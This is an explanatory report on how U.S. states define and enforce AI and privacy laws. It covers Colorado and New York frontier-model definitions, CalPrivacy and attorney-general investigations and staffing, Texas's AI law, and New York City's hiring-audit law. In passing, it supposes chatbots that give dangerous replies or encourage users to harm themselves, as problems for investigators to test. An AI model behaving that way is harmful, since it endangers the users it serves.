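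Hochul signed the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold and dropped both cost tests. The strictest duties now apply to "large frontier developers," which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is more specific than a developer's own estimate of its computing costs, and companies benefit from having one threshold in two states, but neither advantage has much to do with risk. A small laboratory owned by a big retailer can count as large, while an independent laboratory with a more capable model and $400 million in revenue does not.

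Even specialists had trouble following the changes. The January 2026 National Law Review article predicted that the $100 million cost test and the distillation clause would survive. In April, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, listed the computing threshold among the amendment's additions, although it had been in the bill from early on.

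### Three systems under both laws

Three invented systems show how much depends on the wording.

The first is a résumé screener. A software company rents access to a large AI lab's language model and uses it to score job applicants from 0 to 100. An employer in Denver interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants.

The second is an internal model that only a laboratory's staff use, mostly to write code. The laboratory has $5 billion in annual revenue and spent $300 million to train the model, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

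The third comes from a company with 12 employees. The company downloads an open model that another developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on housing data, and sells it as a chatbot that answers renters' questions.

| System | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | New York, June 2025 | New York, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener | Yes | Yes | No | No |
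| Internal model | Not for writing code | Not for writing code | Yes | Yes, though internal use is not "deployment" |
| Fine-tuned chatbot | Not unless it influences a consequential decision | Same, with different conditions | No | Unclear |

Both Colorado laws clearly cover the screener, because its scores decide who gets an interview. The 2024 act did not settle whether the laboratory that rents out the underlying model shared the developer's duties when another company had turned its AI system into a high-risk one. The 2026 law mostly settles this by counting the laboratory as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for its model to be part of such a product.

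Suppose the company now replaces the scores with one-paragraph summaries, and a recruiter reads all of them. The 2024 act probably still applies, since the recruiter uses AI-generated content as a basis for the decision. The 2026 law appears to exempt the screener as a tool used solely to summarize. But a summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job can hurt her as much as a low score. Her lawyer could argue that choosing what to omit is an "inference" that influenced the decision, which would bring the tool back under the law, and the law's text supports this argument as well as the exemption.

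Neither Colorado law covers the internal model while it only writes code. If the laboratory's recruiters used it to rank job applicants in Colorado, the laboratory would become a "deployer," the term for a business that uses a covered system.

New York's June 2025 text counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for "training or developing the frontier model," which seems to mean that same model. A laboratory that used the model to help build its successor would have had to guess whether the exception applied. Under the 2026 text, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to someone else, but large developers must still assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state.

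Both Colorado laws have an exemption for the chatbot that depends partly on its use policy. Under the 2026 law, the policy must forbid use in consequential decisions, and the chatbot must not be "intended by a person" for those decisions. If a landlord ignores the policy and asks the chatbot to choose tenants, the exemption probably fails because the landlord intends that use. The landlord would then have duties, but the small company probably would not, because it never marketed the chatbot for that purpose.

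The chatbot's status in New York is the least certain. Under the June 2025 text, the company was far below the $100 million spending threshold. The 2026 text counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so the original model's 2 × 10²⁶ operations appear to count toward the chatbot and make it a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is a person who "has used" that much computing power, and this company used a tiny fraction of it. The company is therefore probably not a frontier developer, though the question remains open because the definition refers back to the rule that counts the original run. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of businesses outside the definition includes those that use, host or build applications on other companies' models, but does not mention fine-tuning.

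If the company did count, it would have to publish a basic report on its chatbot and notify the state of critical safety incidents. But the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers. A company with 12 employees could reasonably pay a lawyer to find out whether it has these duties, even though the state has little means of enforcing them against it.

### Poor drafting or useful learning

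Legislators may have rewritten both laws because they did not at first understand what they were regulating. Some evidence supports this: Colorado's 2024 list of exempt technologies exempted almost nothing, and New York changed its treatment of distilled models twice in about a year. A drafting office with an engineer to consult might have caught both problems earlier.

It could also mean that legislators were learning. They were writing some of the first laws of their kind, and the sponsor and governor in Colorado both expected changes. Parts of the new Colorado law are clearly better drafted. For example, its rule on component makers resolves a question that anyone building on a rented model would have faced.

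But legislators rewrote both laws before either had applied to any company, so they had no enforcement to learn from. They learned from the people who came to meetings and testified, including companies that would have to comply. Those companies can point out a definition that makes no technical sense, but they also have reason to call a clear definition unworkable.

Politics explains much of the rest of Colorado's rewrite. MultiState's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate* connects the rewrite to White House pressure and legal challenges, and notes that Connecticut also scaled back its approach. The federal lawsuit had already led Colorado's attorney general to promise not to enforce the original act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that his 2024 law was "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps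 "a little bit ahead of my time." His remarks are about political timing and give little evidence of whether the definitions were sound. Dropping impact assessments was a choice about how much to regulate, and improving the definition of AI would not have required it.

### Keeping definitions current

Legislators can leave some details to an agency, which can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Colorado's attorney general may write rules on what "materially influence" means, including examples and presumptions. A rule could specify, for example, whether a summary counts. The attorney general also had to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for all this work, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That might pay for part of a lawyer's time but would not buy much technical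 advice.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York gave its Department of Financial Services broader power to write rules as needed, which California did not give the agency that oversees its law. The department could use this power to clarify how the law treats fine-tuned models, but it probably could not change the 10²⁶ or $500 million thresholds, because legislators wrote both into the statute.

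A state can also borrow standards that experts elsewhere maintain. Colorado's 2024 act accepted the latest version of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as one benchmark for a company's risk program. Colorado's benchmark would have changed whenever NIST updated the framework, at no cost to the state. But a federal agency could then weaken a state's law by weakening its own framework. Such frameworks also describe how to manage risk, so they are little help in deciding which systems a law should cover. The 2026 law dropped the NIST benchmark along with the risk programs.

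Required reviews deal with outdated thresholds more directly. The office that administers New York's law must report to the governor and legislative leaders every year, starting in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, and include any updates it recommends. Legislators would still have to pass those updates, and the 2028 session is the earliest in which they could act on a report.

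## How attorneys general and privacy agencies investigate technology companies

In most states, the attorney general is responsible for finding out whether technology companies obey the law. The same office's lawyers also handle cases about opioids, robocalls and concert tickets. California divides privacy enforcement between its attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy.

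Most AI statutes are too new to judge how well these offices enforce them. Privacy laws have the longest enforcement record. In 2022, California's attorney general announced the first settlement under the state's privacy act, with the cosmetics chain Sephora. Much of the investigative method should carry over to AI, because in both fields investigators have to work out what software does on someone else's computers.

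### From complaint to settlement

An investigation often begins with a complaint. CalPrivacy received 12,546 complaints between July 2023 and March 2026, according to *Enforcement Update* (Macko, 2026), a presentation by the agency's enforcement chief at the time. According to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*, one of the agency's larger cases, against the rural retail chain Tractor Supply, began with a consumer's complaint. Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million. The agency's general counsel told National Law Review that staff can also open a case after they have a bad experience with a company themselves.

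Offices also run sweeps, in which they check many companies for the same violation. California's attorney general swept streaming services in 2024, and the sweep led to two public settlements, according to JD Supra's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date*. The larger was $2.75 million, with Disney. In January 2026 he began another sweep, of grocers, hotels and retailers that may use personal data to charge different people different prices.

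A technologist can do much of the first round of an investigation without the company's help. Some browsers can send every website a signal, such as Global Privacy Control, to opt the user out of the sale of their information. The technologist visits a site with the signal on, records each connection the browser makes, and looks for data still flowing to advertising companies. She then repeats the test with the signal off, in the phone app, and while logged in to an account on another device. Disney failed the last test because it honored the signal only on the device that sent it, even when it knew from the login who the user was.

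Testing from outside can show that data left the browser, but not what the recipient did with it or what the contract between the two companies allowed. To learn that, the attorney general's office sends a civil investigative demand. A lawyer can draft one without technical help, but if it describes a system incorrectly, the company's answer may be accurate but useless. The company will usually argue that the demand is too broad or exposes trade secrets, and the two sides negotiate what it must hand over. Some legislatures have recently allowed these demands in more kinds of cases. Washington extended them in March 2026 to discrimination and wage theft, among other matters, according to DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2026), a law firm's review of state enforcement.

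An AI case requires more documents. For a chatbot, these include the instructions its operator gave it, the filters on its output and the conversation logs that show what a particular user saw.

Testing is harder too, because the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 2 percent of conversations. An investigator who tries 50 conversations has about a 36 percent chance of seeing no dangerous replies, and would need around 150 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. An office can buy an ordinary account and run these tests cheaply, but it needs someone who knows how many to run and how to record the results so that they hold up in court.

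CalPrivacy's case against FedEx, which ended in November 2026 with a fine of $2.975 million, combined legal and technical work. According to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), FedEx claimed not to sell or share personal information while taking part in advertising that tracks people across websites. A lawyer can find that claim by reading the privacy policy, but it takes testing to establish the agency's other findings, that FedEx ignored opt-out signals and that its cookie controls did not work properly. Two lawyers handled the case with help from two "research technologists."

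Most public cases end in a negotiated settlement, and negotiators need technical advice to write verifiable terms. FedEx's settlement requires it to list its online tracking tools every quarter, review new ones before adding them, and test its opt-outs quarterly according to detailed instructions. Disney must apply an opt-out to a user's whole account and accept three years of monitoring. Such terms make the company do the testing, but for years afterward state staff must read the results and be able to recognize a badly designed test.

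If talks fail, an attorney general has to sue, while CalPrivacy can bring the case before its own board. Texas sued five television makers over software that identifies what people are watching. A court dismissed the suit against one of them, TCL, for lack of jurisdiction over the company, according to DLA Piper, which represented TCL.

### How an office gets its staff

A fiscal note gives the first estimate of the staff a new law will need, and that estimate can be small. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) on the state's AI Act predicted that the attorney general's workload would rise "minimally" and that existing funds would cover it. Its estimate of the effect on the courts assumed that companies would obey the law.

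The state's court system thought the act covered any work done within an electronic system, so it asked for 7.6 positions and about $674,000, mostly for probation services. The act's definition was vague, and the analysts read it more narrowly and put the cost at zero. In 2025 the legislature's budget committee gave the courts half a position, for a system that scores the risk posed by people on probation, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025).

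Other states' estimates are much larger. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) concluded that the attorney general would need seven new employees to enforce Senate Bill 5, a broad bill on online safety and AI, partly because the work requires technical expertise. For Texas's AI law, the Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) listed 12 positions by job title and salary. California's figure for its frontier AI law comes from the governor's proposed budget, as described in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

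| Law | New staff for the attorney general | Technical staff among them | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | None | None | None |
| Colorado replacement (2026) | 0.4 of a lawyer, for one year | None | $46,190, once |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | 7 | 2 IT analysts | $628,075 in the first full year, before benefits |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | 12 | 2 data analysts, a programmer and a systems administrator | $1.27 million a year in salaries, plus $4 million a year for outside experts |
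| California SB 53 (2025) | 8 | Not listed | $2.2 million in the first year |

Differences between the laws don't explain the gaps in the estimates. Texas's law mostly forbids intentional misuse of AI, which should create less routine paperwork than the impact assessments and risk programs that Colorado required in 2024. Population doesn't explain the gaps either, since Colorado has more people than Connecticut. The estimates seem to depend mainly on what analysts assumed about enforcement. Colorado's analysts assumed that the attorney general would handle AI complaints alongside other consumer complaints as resources allowed, while analysts in Connecticut and Texas assumed a new program.

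Cost estimates can also shrink as a bill moves through the legislature. Analysts first estimated that Colorado's 2026 replacement bill would require 0.8 of a position and $100,403, then halved the staffing estimate two days later, after amendments. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis's *OFA Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that an earlier AI bill would cost the attorney general $640,000 in its second year. Five weeks later, after Senate amendments, the estimate was at most $295,000. A narrower bill needs fewer people to enforce it, but sponsors also have reason to prefer a low estimate, since an expensive bill can die in an appropriations committee.

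Texas's law came with no appropriation, and according to its fiscal note, agencies need not carry out the law unless legislators fund it specifically. An office that wants the estimated positions has to get them funded in the budget and then fill them.

CalPrivacy's latest expansion shows how long it takes to add staff. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the agency requested more money for enforcement and purchasing. The governor included the request in his January budget proposal, and a Senate subcommittee approved it unanimously on March 12. An Assembly subcommittee had it on its agenda in late April but had not voted by May 1, according to the transcript *Meeting of the California Privacy Protection Agency* (CalPrivacy, 2026). The final budget authorized nine new positions. Chitambira (2026) told the agency's board in *Administrative & Budget Update* that a few people had accepted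 offers by August 7 and that the rest of the hiring would take some months more. California agencies draft such requests the previous fall, so a technologist the agency decided it needed in September 2025 might have started work a year or more later, even though nobody seriously opposed the request.

### Fourteen positions out of 6,093

The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed 6,093 positions and $1.3 billion for California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. Most of the department's staff do work other than investigating technology companies, such as running the state's criminal history database, defending state agencies in court, doing forensic work for local police and regulating gun sales.

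None of the 12 sections in the department's Division of Public Rights is devoted to privacy or technology, and its privacy lawyers work in the consumer protection section. The criminal division has a cybercrime section. The proposed budget would add eight positions for the frontier AI law, four for a law on labeling AI-generated content and two for a law on social media warnings. Those 14 positions would be about one in 435 of the department's total.

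The count excludes existing privacy staff, whom the committee's summary does not list separately. Even if there were 50 of them, privacy and AI would account for only about 1% of positions.

The department has plenty of engineers, but they look after its own computers. A project to replace 17 old firearms databases has 23 continuing positions, more than all the new AI and social media positions combined. Someone who maintains a gun registry could perhaps learn to examine an advertising system, but the department would then need someone else to maintain the registry.

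The four positions for the labeling law would also depend on an unreliable source of money. The state would pay for them from a fund that holds penalties from consumer protection cases. Penalties from one case are meant to pay for the next, but legislators can spend the money on something else first. The state has lent $280 million from the fund to its general budget, with no mandatory repayment date, and officials expected the fund's balance to fall to $1.9 million in 2026–27.

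### What CalPrivacy has done with its staff

California voters created CalPrivacy in 2020, and it could enforce the privacy act from July 2023. It had 53 authorized positions through June 2026, before the nine new ones. Its budget rose from $16.6 million to $19.7 million in July, and most of the increase came from a fund for the state's registry of data brokers, which are companies that sell personal information about people they don't deal with directly. At one point in 2025, only 43 of the 53 positions had permanent staff, according to National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*.

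The agency's enforcement division pairs lawyers with research technologists, some of whom have doctorates in computer science. Mondaq's *A New Era of Privacy Enforcement* reports that the lawyers include former prosecutors, former Federal Trade Commission staff and people who worked for technology companies. At the time, the division had hundreds of open investigations, and complaints had grown from about 150 a month to more than 150 a week.

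Few of those complaints have led to public cases. By May 2026, CalPrivacy and the attorney general had brought about a dozen actions under the privacy act, and CalPrivacy had brought about another dozen under the Delete Act, the state's data broker law. That is roughly one public action for every 500 complaints. The ratio shows how selective the agency has to be, but it does not measure how many violators avoid enforcement, because many complaints must have concerned the same companies or described nothing illegal, and some investigations end privately.

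CalPrivacy's fines have grown. InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* lists fines of $632,500 for Honda, $345,178 for the clothing brand Todd Snyder and $1.1 million for PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to high school games. FedEx's fine was the largest the agency had imposed by itself, and a week later the agency announced a $1.55 million fine for Hertz in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). CalPrivacy also joined the attorney general and district attorneys in a $12.75 million settlement with General Motors over data from connected cars.

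In the first 11 months of 2026, the agency announced orders against at least ten companies, counting FedEx, Hertz and the eight from this year in CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*. Six of the ten paid a total of about $5.8 million, or roughly $110,000 for each of the agency's 53 positions. Each position cost the state about $313,000 a year. The agency has not published the size of its enforcement division, but if a third of the positions belong to it, the orders brought in about $330,000 per enforcement employee and covered about one company for every two of those employees.

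Those cases all settled, and cases that companies contest take far longer. When the attorney general's office asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling, it expected them to litigate one or two cases at a time, with each case lasting about three years. At that rate, each lawyer would finish one case every three to six years. A company accused of breaking an AI law could therefore occupy much of a small team by refusing to settle.

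The smallest cases need almost no technical skill. CalPrivacy (2026) fined SalesIntel, a Virginia company, $36,400 for failing to register as a data broker on time. Staff can prove this kind of violation from the registry and the company's own website. Finding unregistered brokers is harder. About 575 brokers had registered by May 2026, and one board member recalled hearing that there were many thousands. In August the agency brought its first case against a broker under both laws, fining LocateSmarter $116,490, according to Willkie's *CalPrivacy fines data broker for violating the State’s Privacy Act* (2026).

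CalPrivacy is the best-equipped state privacy regulator, but its record so far is little evidence of how well it can regulate AI. Its big cases mostly concern broken opt-outs, excessive demands for identification and misleading notices. Businesses do not have to follow its rules on automated decisions until January 2027. To enforce those rules, its technologists will have to judge whether a business has honestly explained how its software rejects a job applicant, which is much harder to check from a browser than a broken opt-out.

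### Technologists in other states

Other offices have begun to hire in the same way. New York's attorney general has a research department with data scientists, and the office's announcements often name them alongside the lawyers. Connecticut's SB 5, besides the two IT analysts, would have the attorney general work with a nonprofit to start a technology fellowship, which could bring in engineers who would not apply for a permanent state job. Elizabeth Maxeiner, who heads antitrust enforcement for Illinois's attorney general, said in March 2026 that states had invested more in their own staff, including former Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission officials, because federal merger enforcement seemed weaker.

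The skills of technical staff vary more than their job titles suggest. A data analyst can find a pattern in millions of billing records but may never have tested a language model. Texas estimated a salary of $137,066 for the attorney general's one new programmer, which is a good wage in Austin but a fraction of what a leading AI company pays. States are more likely to attract people who want to do this work for its own sake or are early in their careers. They can also share expertise, as CalPrivacy and several attorneys general do by trading methods through the Consortium of Privacy Regulators.

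### Texas and outside counsel

Texas has won far more money than California with a different approach. In June 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a privacy team within his consumer protection division and predicted it would become the largest in the country. CalPrivacy describes its enforcement staff as the largest group of litigators and technologists working only on privacy, but neither Paxton nor CalPrivacy gave a headcount.

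The next month Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. The state had sued in 2022 over a Facebook feature that recognized faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag, arguing that the feature captured people's biometric data without consent. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. Each settlement is more than 450 times as large as CalPrivacy's fine against FedEx.

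The difference arose because Texas's biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, Facebook had millions of users in the state, and the technical facts were unusually accessible. Facebook had publicly explained how its tagging feature worked, and in 2021 it announced that it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Users in Illinois had already won $650 million over the same feature. Texas therefore had to prove less about how the software worked than it would in a case about an unfamiliar AI system.

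Private law firms also worked on both cases for the state. Texas often pays such firms on contingency, giving them a share of whatever the state recovers and nothing if it loses. State law limits the share to 35 percent.

Contingency fees let an attorney general take on a company with a much larger legal budget without asking legislators for money. The outside law firm pays in advance for engineers, document review and expert witnesses, which can be a large expense in a technology case. Texas estimated that outside experts would cost $4 million a year under its AI law, more than three times the salaries of the 12 new employees, and one large case could use up the whole amount. The firm also bears the risk of losing, so it has a reason to turn down weak cases.

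Critics say that private lawyers who profit from a penalty should not exercise the state's power to punish. In 2007 the president ordered federal agencies to avoid contingency-fee contracts, but in 2010 the California Supreme Court allowed them in certain civil cases, provided that government lawyers keep control. Officials can also award the contracts as political favors. Dan Morales, a former Texas attorney general, went to prison after trying to steer part of the legal fees from the state's tobacco settlement to a friend.

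For AI cases, the worst drawback of contingency fees is probably that a law firm earning a share of the money has little reason to hold out for independent testing or years of monitoring. Google said its settlement with Texas required no new changes to its products, though it also said it had changed the relevant policies long before. No firm will work on contingency against a small company whose chatbot has done serious harm but which has no money. When a case ends, the firm's engineers leave, and the state has learned little about the technology.

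### Texas's AI law

Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, took effect in January 2026. It gives the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it, except that licensing agencies can add sanctions on his recommendation after a violation. It creates no private right of action. The attorney general must provide an online complaint form, and a complaint filed there allows him to issue a civil investigative demand. The statute does not mention demands without a complaint, so a sweep like California's might need to rely on another law.

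The state can use the demand to request descriptions of the system's purpose, its training data, its inputs and outputs, and the company's monitoring and safeguards. It can also request the system's known limitations and the metrics the company uses to judge performance. For several of these items, the company has to give only a "high-level description." The state can also request other documents "reasonably necessary" to the investigation, and a skilled investigator would use this provision to get logs and test results. None of these items expressly lets the state run the system itself.

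The attorney general must then give the company written notice and wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue if, in that time, the company fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. This works well for a missing disclosure, because anyone can see whether the company has added it. If the complaint is that a chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves, he needs someone who can test whether the retrained model still does it. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

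The law's main prohibitions depend on intent. A company may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. Statistics showing that a hiring tool rejects twice as many women as men would therefore not be enough to prove a violation. Internal messages would be stronger evidence, and lawyers without technical training know how to look for them. The intent requirement reduces the technical capacity needed to enforce the law, but it leaves out most accidental discrimination. Companies are also presumed to have used reasonable care. A company has a defense if it finds its own violation through adversarial testing, or through internal review while following the federal risk management framework for generative AI.

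### Why offices rely on consumer protection law

Attorneys general investigating AI companies often prefer to use their state's older, general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban covers nearly every business, so investigators don't have to argue about whether a product counts as an "artificial intelligence system." Their offices also have lawyers who have used it for decades. A deception case can rest on what the company told people and evidence that it was untrue, both of which lawyers know how to handle.

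Texas used this approach in September 2024 against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to disclose its products' risks. The state did not have to publish its own measurement of the software's hallucination rate.

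California's attorney general reached a $1.8 million settlement with Lyft that covered both privacy and consumer protection claims. The California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026) said that Lyft had failed to let riders opt out, within its app, of the sale of their data. Texas and Florida are investigating chatbot companies over effects on users' mental health and allegedly deceptive marketing. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, issued an advisory on how the state's existing consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and antitrust laws apply to AI.

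A deception case works only if the company has made a claim. A tenant rejected by software has usually never read anything its maker wrote, and the maker may have promised her nothing. States can instead argue that a practice is unfair even without a false statement, but then they must prove the harm and often how the system caused it, which requires technical work that a deception case can avoid. Deception cases may also lead companies to disclose less. After the Pieces settlement, a careful lawyer might advise a client to stop publishing error rates, which would leave hospitals with less information.

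Disclosure laws partly answer this by forcing companies to make statements that the state can later check. Under California's frontier AI law, for example, a developer that publishes a safety plan and ignores it has broken the law. An investigator can compare a published plan with internal emails, but it is much harder to check a claim that a model failed to help with a bioweapon, because she would have to rerun the test or find someone who can.

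## Enforcing laws on hiring algorithms and other automated decisions

Laws on automated decisions often require companies to test their software and disclose the results. Officials must then determine which companies had to run the test, whether they did, and whether the published figures are meaningful. The best-documented example is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software used in hiring and promotion and is enforced by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city's experience is relevant to states because a state agency enforcing an algorithmic accountability law would do much the same work, and New York City has more residents than most states.

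### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023, after the department had gone through two drafts of its rules. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites, along with the date they began using the tool. They must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that they will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

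Employers can meet the notice requirement by posting a notice on their careers page, so someone who applies through a job board may never see it. An applicant can ask for a different selection process, but the rules do not require the employer to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Null Compliance*, the main early study of the law, that these penalties total at most $547,500 a year.

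Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits. If an audit shows that a tool strongly favors white men, the employer can publish the figures and keep using the tool without violating the law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### What an impact ratio measures

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

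| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80 |

The group with the highest selection rate has a ratio of 1.00, and every other group is compared with it. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The ratio for women in this example is exactly 0.80.

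The ratio does not explain the difference. If the job requires a license that 50 of the men and 40 of the women hold, software that only checked for the license would produce the same table. A ratio of 1.00 can also be misleading if the women who applied were better qualified than the men and should have advanced more often.

The calculation leaves out applicants who do not state their sex or race, though the audit must report how many there were. Suppose another 20 people, all women, applied without stating their sex. The published ratio would be 0.80 whether the software advanced or rejected them. The true ratio would be 0.67 if it rejected all 20, because it would have advanced 40 of 120 women, and 1.00 if it advanced all 20.

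When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. If a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each are above the median, the audit ratio is 1.00, meaning the two rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25. An investigator could find this only by asking for the scores and the cutoff the employer used.

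The ratio is also unstable for small groups. In an example the city published with its rules, a tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids such swings but removes the groups with the fewest applicants from the results.

The figures may also describe other companies' applicants. An employer can rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that had scored imaginary applicants with a random number generator, so its results did not show how the tool treats real ones.

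Part of the problem is that the rules require little of auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the auditor decides how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can meet the minimum requirements by doing arithmetic on a spreadsheet from the vendor, without examining the software.

### What employers published

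Wright and colleagues studied compliance a few months after enforcement began. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned toward professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

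Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

Wright and colleagues could count the employers that had complied with the law, but not those that had violated it, so their study does not show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. An employer that posted nothing might not use such software, or might use it in a way the law does not cover. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have put the audit somewhere the students did not look, or have hidden a bad result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance," meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one.

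Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere.

The results that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One New York employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups. It did not reply when the researchers asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

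An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise against publishing, because a low ratio on a public website is useful evidence for a rejected applicant who wants to sue for discrimination. Such a lawsuit can cost the employer far more than the city's penalties.

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later collected every audit they could find through early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. Of these audits, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier study because an audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.80 for the audit to be counted.

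The bigger problem was missing information. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The researchers calculated how low each ratio could be if every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question, as in the example of the 20 applicants above. In that worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.80. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share would be 28 percent.

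Anyone who knew the definition of an impact ratio could have spotted some of the mistakes. More than half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rules require. The researchers could not find the date of the tool's first use for 86 percent of the audits, although employers must publish that date. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one.

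### The Comptroller's audit

The State Comptroller's auditors examined what the department did between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded that its enforcement was "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied on complaints and received only two about automated hiring tools, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, to complain about such tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these bias audits.

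Better call routing would probably not have produced many more complaints. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report an employer that used a tool without a bias audit or the required notices. A rejected applicant can do that only if she knows that software scored her, and she may not know if the employer never sent the required notice. Even if she knows, she cannot see how much weight the employer gave the score, which determines whether the law applied.

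The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, which it found through the work of the Cornell researchers and the ACLU, and identified one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these potential violations. The difference seems to have come from how the department did its reviews. Its staff had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for checking audits but did not use it. They also could have asked for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which employs technical staff, but did not.

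The department had access to expertise but did not use it. Some of the work did not need an expert, since a lawyer with a one-page checklist could have looked for a missing date or an impact ratio above 1. Judging whether a vendor's test data was realistic is harder, and the technology office could have helped with that.

Checking the 32 companies also could not uncover the worst violations, because all of them had published something. To find employers that used a covered tool and published nothing, the department would have had to start its own investigations. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to do this, but the auditors found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

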